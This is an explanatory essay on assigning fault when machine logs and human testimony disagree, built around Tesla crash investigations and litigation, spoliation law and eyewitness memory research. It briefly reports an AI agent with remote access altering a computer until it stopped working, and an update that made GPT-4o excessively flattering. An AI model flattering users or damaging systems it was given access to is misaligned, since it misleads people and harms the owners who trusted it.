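# Attributing fault in joint human and AI failures when logs and testimony disagree

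## What it means for logs and testimony to disagree

When a person and an automated system act together and something goes wrong, an investigator usually has both logs and human accounts of what each of them did. A log is any record that a machine makes of its own actions or its user's, such as a car's telemetry, the contents of a flight recorder, or the transcript of an AI system's session. A human account is what a person involved says happened, in an interview, a written statement or sworn testimony. When the two conflict, the investigator has to work out which to believe on each disputed point before anyone can fairly say who was at fault. The investigator can err by believing a faulty log over a truthful person, or a mistaken person over a sound log.

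### Two crashes in one Texas county

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, about 550 feet from its owner's house, hit a tree and burned. Both men inside died. Local officers found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. In KHOU's *Two dead in wreck involving Tesla*, the constable, Mark Herman, said his investigators were "100 percent certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat on impact. Suspicion fell on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the human driver stays responsible for driving (SAE Level 2). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled, and the police prepared search warrants for the data, according to DW's *US regulators probe deadly Tesla crash*.

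The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took almost two years to complete its investigation. In May the NTSB (2021) reported that the owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat. Fire had destroyed the car's main data storage and damaged the unit holding the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, pedal and other data around a crash, but the board's laboratory recovered data from it. In October the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied and that the car had reached 67 mph in the last five seconds. KERA News (2021) added that the accelerator had at times been pressed as far as 98.8% and that both belts had been buckled. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) summarised the final report, which concluded that the driver had apparently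 moved to the back seat after the crash. Autopilot could not have been running, because the street had no lane lines.

So the officers were wrong and the recorder was right. The opposite happened in Britain's Post Office cases, where the accounting computer showed false shortfalls and branch managers correctly denied taking money.

The Spring case is a slightly odd example, though, because nobody who spoke to the press had seen the crash. The officers inferred where the men had been sitting from where the bodies lay, and they were certain they were right. Their inference did not allow for the possibility that a dying man had climbed over a seat. Herman had even considered the height between front and back, and called such a move "almost impossible".

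A crash in Katy, in the same county, comes closer to a true conflict between a log and a participant's testimony. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports from court records that the driver remembered driving on Highway 6 in Full Self-Driving mode (a driver-assistance system, despite its name) and said that he then "passed out". But according to the data in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was doing more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street.

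The conflict between the logs and the driver's testimony shrinks when the claims are examined one at a time, though together they seem to imply that he lied or the equipment failed. He said the car was in self-driving mode. The NTSB wrote both that he had engaged the system and that he had overridden it, so his statement is true in one sense and misleading in another. He also said he passed out. A pedal reading shows the pedal's position but not whether the driver was awake, and an unconscious man's foot can rest on an accelerator.

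ABC7 Chicago describes court records alleging that the steering wheel turned right where the car was due to turn left, that nobody touched the brake, and that tests for seizure, stroke and heart attack came back negative. The negative tests are evidence against some medical causes of losing consciousness, but not all of them. In its lawsuit against Tesla and the driver, the victim's family raised a third possibility, that the car accelerated by itself. Their lawyer says in ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026) that a man with his foot down all through such a collision "should have a shattered leg", and the NTSB recorded only minor injuries to the driver.

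One pedal reading therefore has at least three possible explanations: a deliberate press, an unconscious press, and a reading that did not reflect the driver's foot. Only a deliberate press would contradict the driver's statement that he passed out. If he pressed the pedal while unconscious, his statement and the log are both correct.

### A log is also a report

A log is a selective account of an event. Engineers decide beforehand which quantities a recorder samples, how often, and for how many seconds. In the Spring crash, the recorder held data on belts, speed and the accelerator, but not on who was sitting where or whether a man moved between seats after the impact. The final report, as Krisher quotes it, described the accelerator's movement as "consistent with driver activity", which is an inference. The board also used the home video and a laboratory examination of the steering wheel,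 which an impact had damaged, to place the owner in the driver's seat.

The same holds for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite a case in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer and the agent changed the system until the machine no longer worked. They argue that an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to find out why such an incident happened. These exist only if a developer or operator decided to keep them. Public incident databases usually lack the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working), because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. Sometimes information is missing because it never reached the agent. Ezell and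 colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the surrounding software doesn't pass it all the error messages. Even an accurate transcript of what that agent received would not contain the messages it never got.

The company that built the machine is often the first to interpret its log. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that three days after the Katy crash, Tesla's head of AI posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way, reached 73 mph, and kept the pedal down even after the crash. Tesla was about to become a defendant, so it had an interest in how the log was read. The NTSB later agreed with Tesla about the override, but in June outsiders had no way of knowing whether Tesla was right on that point.

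### Event, cause and fault

"What happened?" can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one and believing that the others are settled.

Logs and testimony can disagree about the event, its cause, or who was at fault. Logs are most useful for questions about the event, such as whether someone was in the seat, whether the pedal was down, or whether the agent ran the command. A log alone can't establish the cause, because a cause is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Finding fault also requires a standard for what the person or company owed to others, and a judgement that they fell short of it.

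The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), Australia's counterpart to the NTSB, builds the first two into its method. Its *Investigation report terminology* explains that an investigator tests first whether a condition existed and then whether it had influence. The condition counts as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious, or if another contributing factor would probably have been absent. The bureau does not go on to apportion blame, because its purpose is to prevent future accidents.

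Lawyers use a similar test, the "but-for" test, under which conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test works in most cases, but the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on where it fails. If two hunters independently shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot would have killed, the test implies that neither hunter caused the death.

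With people and automation, the more common problem is that the test counts everyone as a cause. In a San Antonio crash involving a Ford in its hands-free driving mode, the NTSB found that neither the driver nor the system braked before impact. If braking by either would have prevented the collision, both omissions were causes, and the test doesn't show how to divide responsibility between them. The board attributed the crash to the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, likely by the navigation screen, and attributed that distraction to overreliance on the system. This explanation involves both the human and the machine, but it does not settle what Ford owed the driver or what the driver owed the man he hit.

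A safety board's list of contributing factors is a poor guide to who was at fault, because a factor can be on the list even if it probably didn't contribute to the accident itself. The ATSB judges each factor by its link to the next one in the chain, and requires a probability of at least 66% at each link. Suppose a chain has three links, each with a probability of 70%, and the most remote factor can act only through that chain. The probability that this factor contributed to the accident is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The finding is still useful to a bureau looking for hazards to fix, but a court asking whether the factor more likely than not contributed to a death in the accident would have to answer no.

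Cause and fault are not always easy to separate in court. The ATSB's 2008 report quotes an Australian chief justice, Anthony Mason, who doubted that judges can settle causation purely as a question of fact and leave value judgements until afterwards. Investigators can and should still separate cause from fault in their written findings, if only so that readers can see where the evidence ends.

### Who investigates, and how sure they must be

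After the Katy crash, at least five parties were examining the same few seconds. The NTSB was looking for a probable cause, and the federal vehicle-safety regulator had opened a special investigation. The sheriff's office had arrested the driver for manslaughter; as of 16 July he had entered no plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The family was suing in civil court, and Tesla was reading its own data. If the driver had been an employee in a company car, his employer would have been examining the crash too.

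| Who investigates | What the inquiry is for | How sure it must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety board | Preventing the next accident | "Probable", which the ATSB sets at 66% or more |
| Civil court | Deciding whether one party owes another compensation | More likely than not |
| Prosecutor and criminal court | Deciding whether to convict and punish | Beyond reasonable doubt (a charge needs less) |
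| Employer | Discipline, retraining, changes to procedure | Varies with contract, policy and employment law |
| AI developer | Fixing the product, and often defending it | No fixed standard |

The thresholds differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that a standard of proof sets, for whoever decides the facts, "the degree of confidence our society thinks he should have". In a civil suit, a wrong answer hurts either side about equally, so the law requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, so criminal law requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a requirement the Court traced in *In re Winship* (1970) back at least to the early years of the United States.

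Suppose the evidence in a crash makes it 80% probable that the driver was awake and pressing the pedal. A civil court can find that he was, and a safety board using the Australian scale can call it probable. A criminal jury should acquit if the charge depends on his having done so, because a one-in-five chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt on almost any reading. All three have read the log correctly, and the acquittal does not show that the recorder was faulty.

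A court needs more than a failure rate to decide what caused a particular failure. The ATSB's 2008 report describes an engine type in which one manufacturing defect causes 51% of failures. That figure alone does not prove that the defect caused the next failure; someone has to connect the defect to that engine. The same applies to claims about automated driving. KHOU reported that on the Saturday of the Spring crash, Musk tweeted company figures according to which an accident was ten times less likely with Autopilot engaged than in an average vehicle. He was not writing about the crash, and no such figure could show what one car did that night. After the Katy crash, he said that the driver's story made no sense because the system drives slowly in neighbourhoods. How a system usually behaves is evidence, but it is a weak substitute for data from the car in question. Australian judges also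 ask for stronger evidence when an allegation is more serious, even where the civil standard of proof stays the same.

Developers have the best access, but they are often less certain about what went wrong than outsiders would expect. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had every log it had chosen to keep, but as Ezell and colleagues note, it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

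The findings of one inquiry can't always be used in another, either. The U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from use in a civil suit for damages over that accident, and safety boards often have separate rules protecting what witnesses tell them. The Katy family's lawyers therefore can't present the board's eventual conclusion to a jury and have to build their case from other evidence, which is why it matters that the suit demanded that Tesla preserve the recorder data, the Autopilot data and the camera footage. The term "probable cause" can also mislead, because the NTSB uses it for its finding about why an accident happened, while in American criminal law it is the threshold for an arrest. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributes the Spring crash to excessive speed and loss of control, owing to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines,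 but no court has to adopt that finding.

Any investigator does best to secure the records first, because fire, overwriting or an owner with a stake in the outcome can destroy or remove them. The next step is to take the human account. The investigator can then read the logs, test whether they are intact, complete and accurate, and weigh them against the account point by point, as with the pedal in Katy. Assigning fault should come last, but in Spring the officers announced who had not been driving before anyone had opened the recorder.

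## Securing the logs, and what follows when they are missing or withheld

Many logs last only days or weeks, so an investigator's first job, before reading them, is to stop people and machines from deleting them. The steps below are roughly in order of urgency.

1. Send a preservation notice to whoever holds the records, telling them to suspend deletion. The notice should name each kind of record (camera footage, pedal data, server copies, agent transcripts) and the time window. It also fixes a date after which the recipient can hardly claim not to have known that the data mattered.
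2. Copy the storage itself, and not only a report exported from it. An exported report contains whatever the manufacturer's software selects. A bit-for-bit copy of a memory chip also captures deleted files that nothing has overwritten yet, and traces of when the machine created and sent them. The examiner then computes a hash of the copy (a short string that almost certainly comes out different if anything in the data changes) and works from duplicates.
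3. Fix the software and model version. Cars receive updates over the air, and AI developers change models behind an unchanged product name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. An investigator who reruns an agent's task a month later may be testing a different system.
4. Write down who handled what: every handover, every time someone connected or powered a device, and what they did with it.
5. Ask every other party that may hold a copy. For a car, that means the manufacturer, the police, the insurer, the phone company and any neighbour with a camera. For an AI agent, it means the model's developer, the company that built the agent on top of the model, and the operators of whatever tools the agent used.

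The wreck also needs protecting, because the car's computers may be scrapped with it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson tells owners to expect the insurer to write the car off, and to ask the insurer to hold the car until someone has worked out what happened. Nobody should switch on a device before an examiner has copied it, because a computer usually writes to its own storage when it starts up and may overwrite deleted files that the examiner wanted.

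### How logs disappear

A log can be lost without anyone intending it. Storage is finite, so many recorders overwrite their oldest data. A home security camera like the one that filmed the Spring driver getting into his seat may keep footage for only a few weeks. Companies also set their systems to delete data automatically after a set period, to save money or to comply with privacy law, which in Europe forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

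Logs from AI services can be harder to secure because some developers offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer generally does not store prompts and answers after responding. A preservation notice sent to such a developer is too late even on the day of the incident. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it stored nothing of theirs. If an agent running under such a contract wipes a database, the only full transcript may be the one saved by the customer's own software, and the customer may have the most to lose from its disclosure.

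### The crash in Key Largo

Several of these problems came up in Benavides v. Tesla, a federal lawsuit over a crash in Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

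McGee's account was consistent and unfavourable to him. He told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking" and "I dropped my phone." He told the police that he had been using cruise control, had looked down and had run the stop sign. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom set out the parties' agreed and disputed facts, quotes both conversations. His account differs from the agreed facts on one detail. McGee said that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up, but Bloom wrote that he failed to brake before striking the Tahoe. He may have pressed the pedal too late to have any effect, or remembered pressing it when he had only intended to.

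His expectations of the car are harder to establish. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs, and that watching the road was his job. He also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible, and the plaintiffs' case depended on the last one.

Nobody doubted that the driver, McGee, had been inattentive. He was looking at the floor, so he could not say what the car had detected and done in the meantime. According to the agreed facts, the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible alert and never engaged its emergency brakes. McGee had pressed the accelerator hard enough to override Autopilot's 45 mph limit but too lightly to turn Autopilot off. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert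 but no recorded reason. Tesla's data also showed that in three months of ownership McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, which he often got around by putting the car into park and then back into drive.

### The missing snapshot

When a Tesla crashes, its Autopilot computer normally sends the relevant data wirelessly to the company in a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. From May 2023 onwards, the plaintiffs asked for crash data and the video. Tesla produced forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs, and said that it had no snapshot.

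Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes Tesla's search for the snapshot. Tesla's system is meant to list each arriving snapshot in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpack the files and spread them across its servers under a trip ID. Tesla looked for both IDs, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. That conclusion was justified only if every snapshot that reached the servers got an index entry and kept it.

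Meanwhile the Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla extracted some more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot from the computer's data and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that it had held the data since the start of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

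The jury heard at trial how the police failed to get the Autopilot data, and Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* quotes the transcript. Corporal Riso, the homicide investigator, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso said the lawyer told him that a letter would be enough and what to put in it. Tesla then sent material that included call logs and an owner's manual but not the Autopilot data. In June 2019 Riso took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had not powered up the Autopilot computer that day. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' engineer, concluded from evidence on the computer that someone had powered it up that day.

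Moore's side made more progress by making a bit-for-bit copy of the memory chip. The copy contained the snapshot's file name, its checksum (a kind of hash) and the path to which the car had sent it within about three minutes of the crash. The article is openly hostile to Tesla, and its headline says the company lied, a stronger claim than the judge made. It also says Tesla handed over its server copy in May 2025 because a sanctions hearing was approaching, but Bloom had already ruled on sanctions in April. The testimony it quotes is more useful than its commentary.

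The two sides explained the failure differently. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that the company had steered the highway patrol away from it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the car's own copy. They asked Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to declare Autopilot defective. Tesla called the episode a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, in circumstances it had never faced before. It said it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods the plaintiffs' consultant used. It also argued that a magistrate judge's instruction of March 2024 was not an order it could have disobeyed, because the parties had never agreed on a written version.

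On 14 April 2025 Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent. She was "not persuaded" that it had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy evidence, and she refused both of the plaintiffs' requests. She found that the delay had lost them time and money but had not damaged their case, because their experts already had the snapshot and trial was three months away. Tesla had to pay all the fees and costs reasonably related to producing and testing the snapshot and the video.

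Her ruling does not clear Tesla of bad faith. She found the evidence insufficient against a burden of proof she described as exceptionally high, and she worked from depositions and written arguments, before the witnesses had testified at trial. But nothing published since establishes that anyone at Tesla set out to hide the file. A badly searched index would explain the false statements to the plaintiffs. It is a weaker explanation for why Riso did not get the Autopilot data, even though he had asked Tesla for its crash data within weeks of the crash. Still, a lawyer who had never heard of the snapshot could have drafted the same letter.

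Neither Riso's letter nor the unwritten order clearly covered the underlying data. Tesla maintained that the March 2024 hearing had concerned only logs and the augmented video, not the snapshot, although the snapshot was needed to make the video. A request should be in writing and name both the underlying data and the product made from it, and the party that holds the data should not draft the request.

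The two sides continued to disagree after the data was recovered. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) stated that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last twenty seconds, while Electrek quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer telling the court that the snapshot showed his hands off it. Tesla also counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. According to Bloom's summary of the facts, the car warned McGee about 66 seconds before impact that its cruise control would not brake, and gave no later alert except the one when Autopilot switched off. If both are right, nearly all of Tesla's warnings fell within about nine seconds, more than a minute before the crash, which the count alone does not show.

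### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The same article notes that under most states' rules, a driver who was 67% responsible and sued Tesla for his own injuries would have collected nothing.

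Nobody outside the jury room knows how much the missing snapshot contributed to the punitive award. Tesla argued that it had tainted the whole trial. According to Tesla, Bloom decided after the jury had heard the evidence that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, yet she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt." Tesla's motion also quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Cummings was not in the jury room, but Tesla's worry is fair, because the jurors may have punished the company for bad faith even though Bloom had declined to.

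Bloom let the verdict stand, writing in February 2026 that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the appeal is pending, and the Chamber's coalition filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to vacate the verdict.

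The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief the same day, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want judgment for Tesla or a new trial. Failing that, they want punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

The same article says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the crash data. This appears to confuse the case with another lawsuit. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes very similar wording from an order of 23 October 2025, but a Florida state judge issued that order under state rules, and it concerned vehicle test records. Tesla had been under discovery orders in that case since September 2023. In March 2025 it produced thousands of pages without the test reports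 the plaintiffs had requested, and in July it produced 123,000 pages at once. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, quotes a description of the format as "virtually useless to the plaintiffs." The family later asked for sanctions that would have ended the case. The blog flyingpenguin, which is hostile to Tesla, reports in *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire* that a second judge recommended an adverse jury instruction instead, and that Tesla denied any intentional withholding.

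The finding of wilfulness in the state case and the finding of negligence in Benavides are consistent because they concern different records and different conduct. Confusing the two would wrongly suggest that a court has found that Tesla deliberately hid the Key Largo snapshot.

### Blacked-out crash reports

A company can also give a record to the government and keep it from everyone else. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask the agency to black out parts as confidential business information.

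*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) states that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and has redacted the crash narrative in 99.9% of them. Tesla also redacts the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially no narratives. The percentages are Electrek's own count from NHTSA's data, not an official statistic, so anyone relying on them should repeat the count on the agency's files.

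Tesla's large share of the reports is weak evidence about safety because, as Lambert points out, its cars probably cover more miles with driver assistance on than any other company's. But the redactions slow independent checking. Electrek has had to identify individual crashes by matching the visible fields, such as the city, vehicle and time, against local news.

Redaction hides a crash narrative from the public but not from NHTSA, and a court can still order the company to produce it. A redaction is also almost no evidence of what happened in a particular crash. If Tesla redacts practically every narrative, it redacts those that would clear it as well as those that would embarrass it.

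### What the law does about an absent log

Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The classic remedy is an adverse inference, in which the judge or jury assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have preserved the records for litigation but lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, not just that it was grossly negligent, before presuming that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury that it may or must presume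 so, or ending the case.

Midpage, a legal research service, summarises a case that met this test. The defendants had wiped data, and said they were protecting privacy or had uploaded the files again. A magistrate judge recommended sanctions that would end the case, and the court found that the defendants had intentionally destroyed key evidence and that such sanctions were appropriate. Rule 37(e) would not have helped the Benavides plaintiffs, because their experts recovered the snapshot. Bloom instead applied the part of Rule 37 on disobeying discovery orders.

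European law will soon put more pressure on the company that holds the log. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law, and it covers products, including software, that reach the market after that date. Under Article 9, a person who presents enough to make a plausible claim that a product injured them can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Under the directive's preamble, evidence includes documents that the defendant would have to create by compiling what it already holds, which might well cover something like Tesla's augmented video.

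If the defendant fails to disclose evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant may rebut the presumption, but the claimant need not prove that anyone intended to hide anything. On facts like those in Benavides, a careless search of the servers could therefore be enough to trigger it. The presumption covers only the defect, so the claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the crash. A separate provision eases that burden where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect or causal link is likely.

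Companies can't disclose logs that were never made, and the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. They also agreed on a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Cars fall under separate vehicle rules, and an ordinary coding or shopping agent is not high-risk merely because it can do damage.

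Germany has a narrower rule for cars. Section 63a of its Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with highly or fully automated driving functions to store their position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The owner must arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need it to pursue or defend a claim over an accident. The record can show who was in control, but not whether the driver was watching or what the system had detected. The rule would not have covered McGee's car, because with driver assistance the human remains the driver throughout.

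These retention periods are short compared with the timeline of a real lawsuit. Benavides's family sued three days before the second anniversary of the crash, and the plaintiffs first asked for the crash data about four years after the crash. Under a six-month rule, a company could have deleted everything long before then. Germany extends its six-month period to three years if the vehicle was in an accident, which would have covered the filing of the suit but not the request for the data. Plaintiffs therefore cannot rely on the legal minimum in place of an early preservation notice.

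### When an adverse inference is fair

A missing log is evidence against the party that lost it only if a damaging log was more likely to be lost than a harmless one. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under a rival explanation. Suppose a company's servers delete every transcript after 30 days and nobody asks for one until day 60. The transcript will be gone whatever it contained, so the ratio is 1 and its absence is not evidence for either explanation. The loss of the Spring car's main storage to fire was also innocent, as is a deletion that privacy law requires.

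Now suppose that the company received a preservation notice on day 5, and that companies in this position lose 5% of such logs by accident and deliberately delete 10% of the remaining damaging ones. (Both figures are invented.) A damaging log would go missing 14.5% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, a ratio of 2.9. An investigator who began at even odds should now think it about 74% probable that the missing log was damaging. This is useful evidence, but far from proof that the company destroyed the log. If the investigator then learns that a disk failed by accident, the ratio returns to about 1.

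The main task is therefore to find out how the log went missing. A deletion rule that predates the incident suggests an innocent loss, unless someone had the chance to suspend it and did not. The loss is more suspicious when only selected data survives. After the Katy crash, Tesla's head of AI published the pedal reading within three days, and a company that can do that would struggle to explain why it could not find the rest of the same data. The people involved deserve the same scrutiny. A driver gives the police reason for suspicion by wiping a dashcam after they have asked for the footage, but not if the camera recorded over it on its usual schedule.

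The inference should also cover only what the log would have recorded. If Tesla had deliberately and permanently destroyed the Key Largo snapshot, a jury could fairly have assumed that it showed the car detecting the Tahoe and failing to brake. The jury could not have assumed anything about what McGee believed Autopilot would do, because no sensor recorded that.

The EU's presumption is meant instead to penalize withholding evidence, whatever the evidence would have shown, so it can be good policy even where withholding the evidence is only a weak sign of what it contained. An investigator trying to establish what happened has no such reason to draw a stronger conclusion than the probabilities support. A company that decided years ago to keep no logs of a risky agent may well be at fault for that decision, but the decision is not evidence of what the agent did on the day of the failure.

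## Taking and judging the human account

An examiner cannot copy a memory and work from the duplicate, as they can with a log. After an incident, people talk to colleagues, read the news and answer questions, and any of these can change what they remember without their noticing. The investigator should therefore collect the human account almost as urgently as the log, and know beforehand which parts of it are likely to be reliable.

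### How a question changes the answer

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes. After each film the students wrote down what they had seen and then answered specific questions, including one about the cars' speed. Nine students read a question asking how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and the other groups read the same question with a different verb. Students who read "smashed into" estimated 40.8 mph on average, those who read "hit" estimated 34.0, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8.

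The true speeds made almost no difference to the students' estimates. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students put the 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph on average and the two 40 mph crashes at 39.7 and 36.1 mph. Changing the verb had a larger effect, moving their estimates by up to nine miles an hour.

Loftus and Palmer then tested whether the verb could change students' memories as well as their guesses about speed. They showed another 150 students a film of a crash and asked some of them about the speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had read "smashed into", 16 said yes, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who had read no question about speed. The gap between the two verbs was smaller but remained among students who had given similar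 speed estimates, so the verb seems to have affected more than those estimates.

Two-thirds of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer, and these were students watching films with nothing at stake. But investigators often ask more loaded questions, such as "Why didn't you brake?", which assumes the driver didn't.

### When confidence is worth something

A witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy under fairly narrow conditions. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, pooled 15 experiments in which adults tried to pick a culprit out of a police-style lineup, with one suspect among people known to be innocent. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time. Those with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

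Those figures apply to a first test, with a fair lineup, no hints from the officer, and a statement of confidence taken within minutes. In one experiment with an unfair lineup, the innocent suspect's picture was a lightly altered photo of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. One study with fair lineups also found below-average accuracy at high confidence, about 86%, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why.

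A witness's confidence also grows after the first test, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim in North Carolina, hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

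*Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett, 2021) makes the recommendation in its title because a lineup leaves the witness with a memory of the suspect's face. At the next test, the face may feel familiar from the lineup rather than the crime. Wixted told Medical Xpress (2021) that once a memory is contaminated, "there is no way to decontaminate it."

Most of this research is about identifying strangers. Wixted and Wells deliberately left out studies of how well people recall details. A driver who says "I pressed the brake" is recalling a detail about his own movements, so the 97% figure does not apply to him. It would be too high even as an analogy, because it leaves out witnesses who picked a filler. The police can discard those answers because they know the fillers are innocent, but an investigator has no list of known wrong answers for a driver.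 In one of the 15 experiments, the most confident witnesses were 84.9% accurate if filler picks count as errors.

The advice about timing probably does carry over. Loftus and Palmer found that later information changed people's memories of a car crash, so the problem is not limited to faces. An operator's first account, given before anyone has told him what the log contains, deserves more weight than later ones. Hesitation in that first account is a warning, even if he is certain by the hearing. Certainty from the start is a less reliable guide, because some drivers have been certain from the start about which pedal they pressed and were wrong.

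### What witnesses saw of Flight 587

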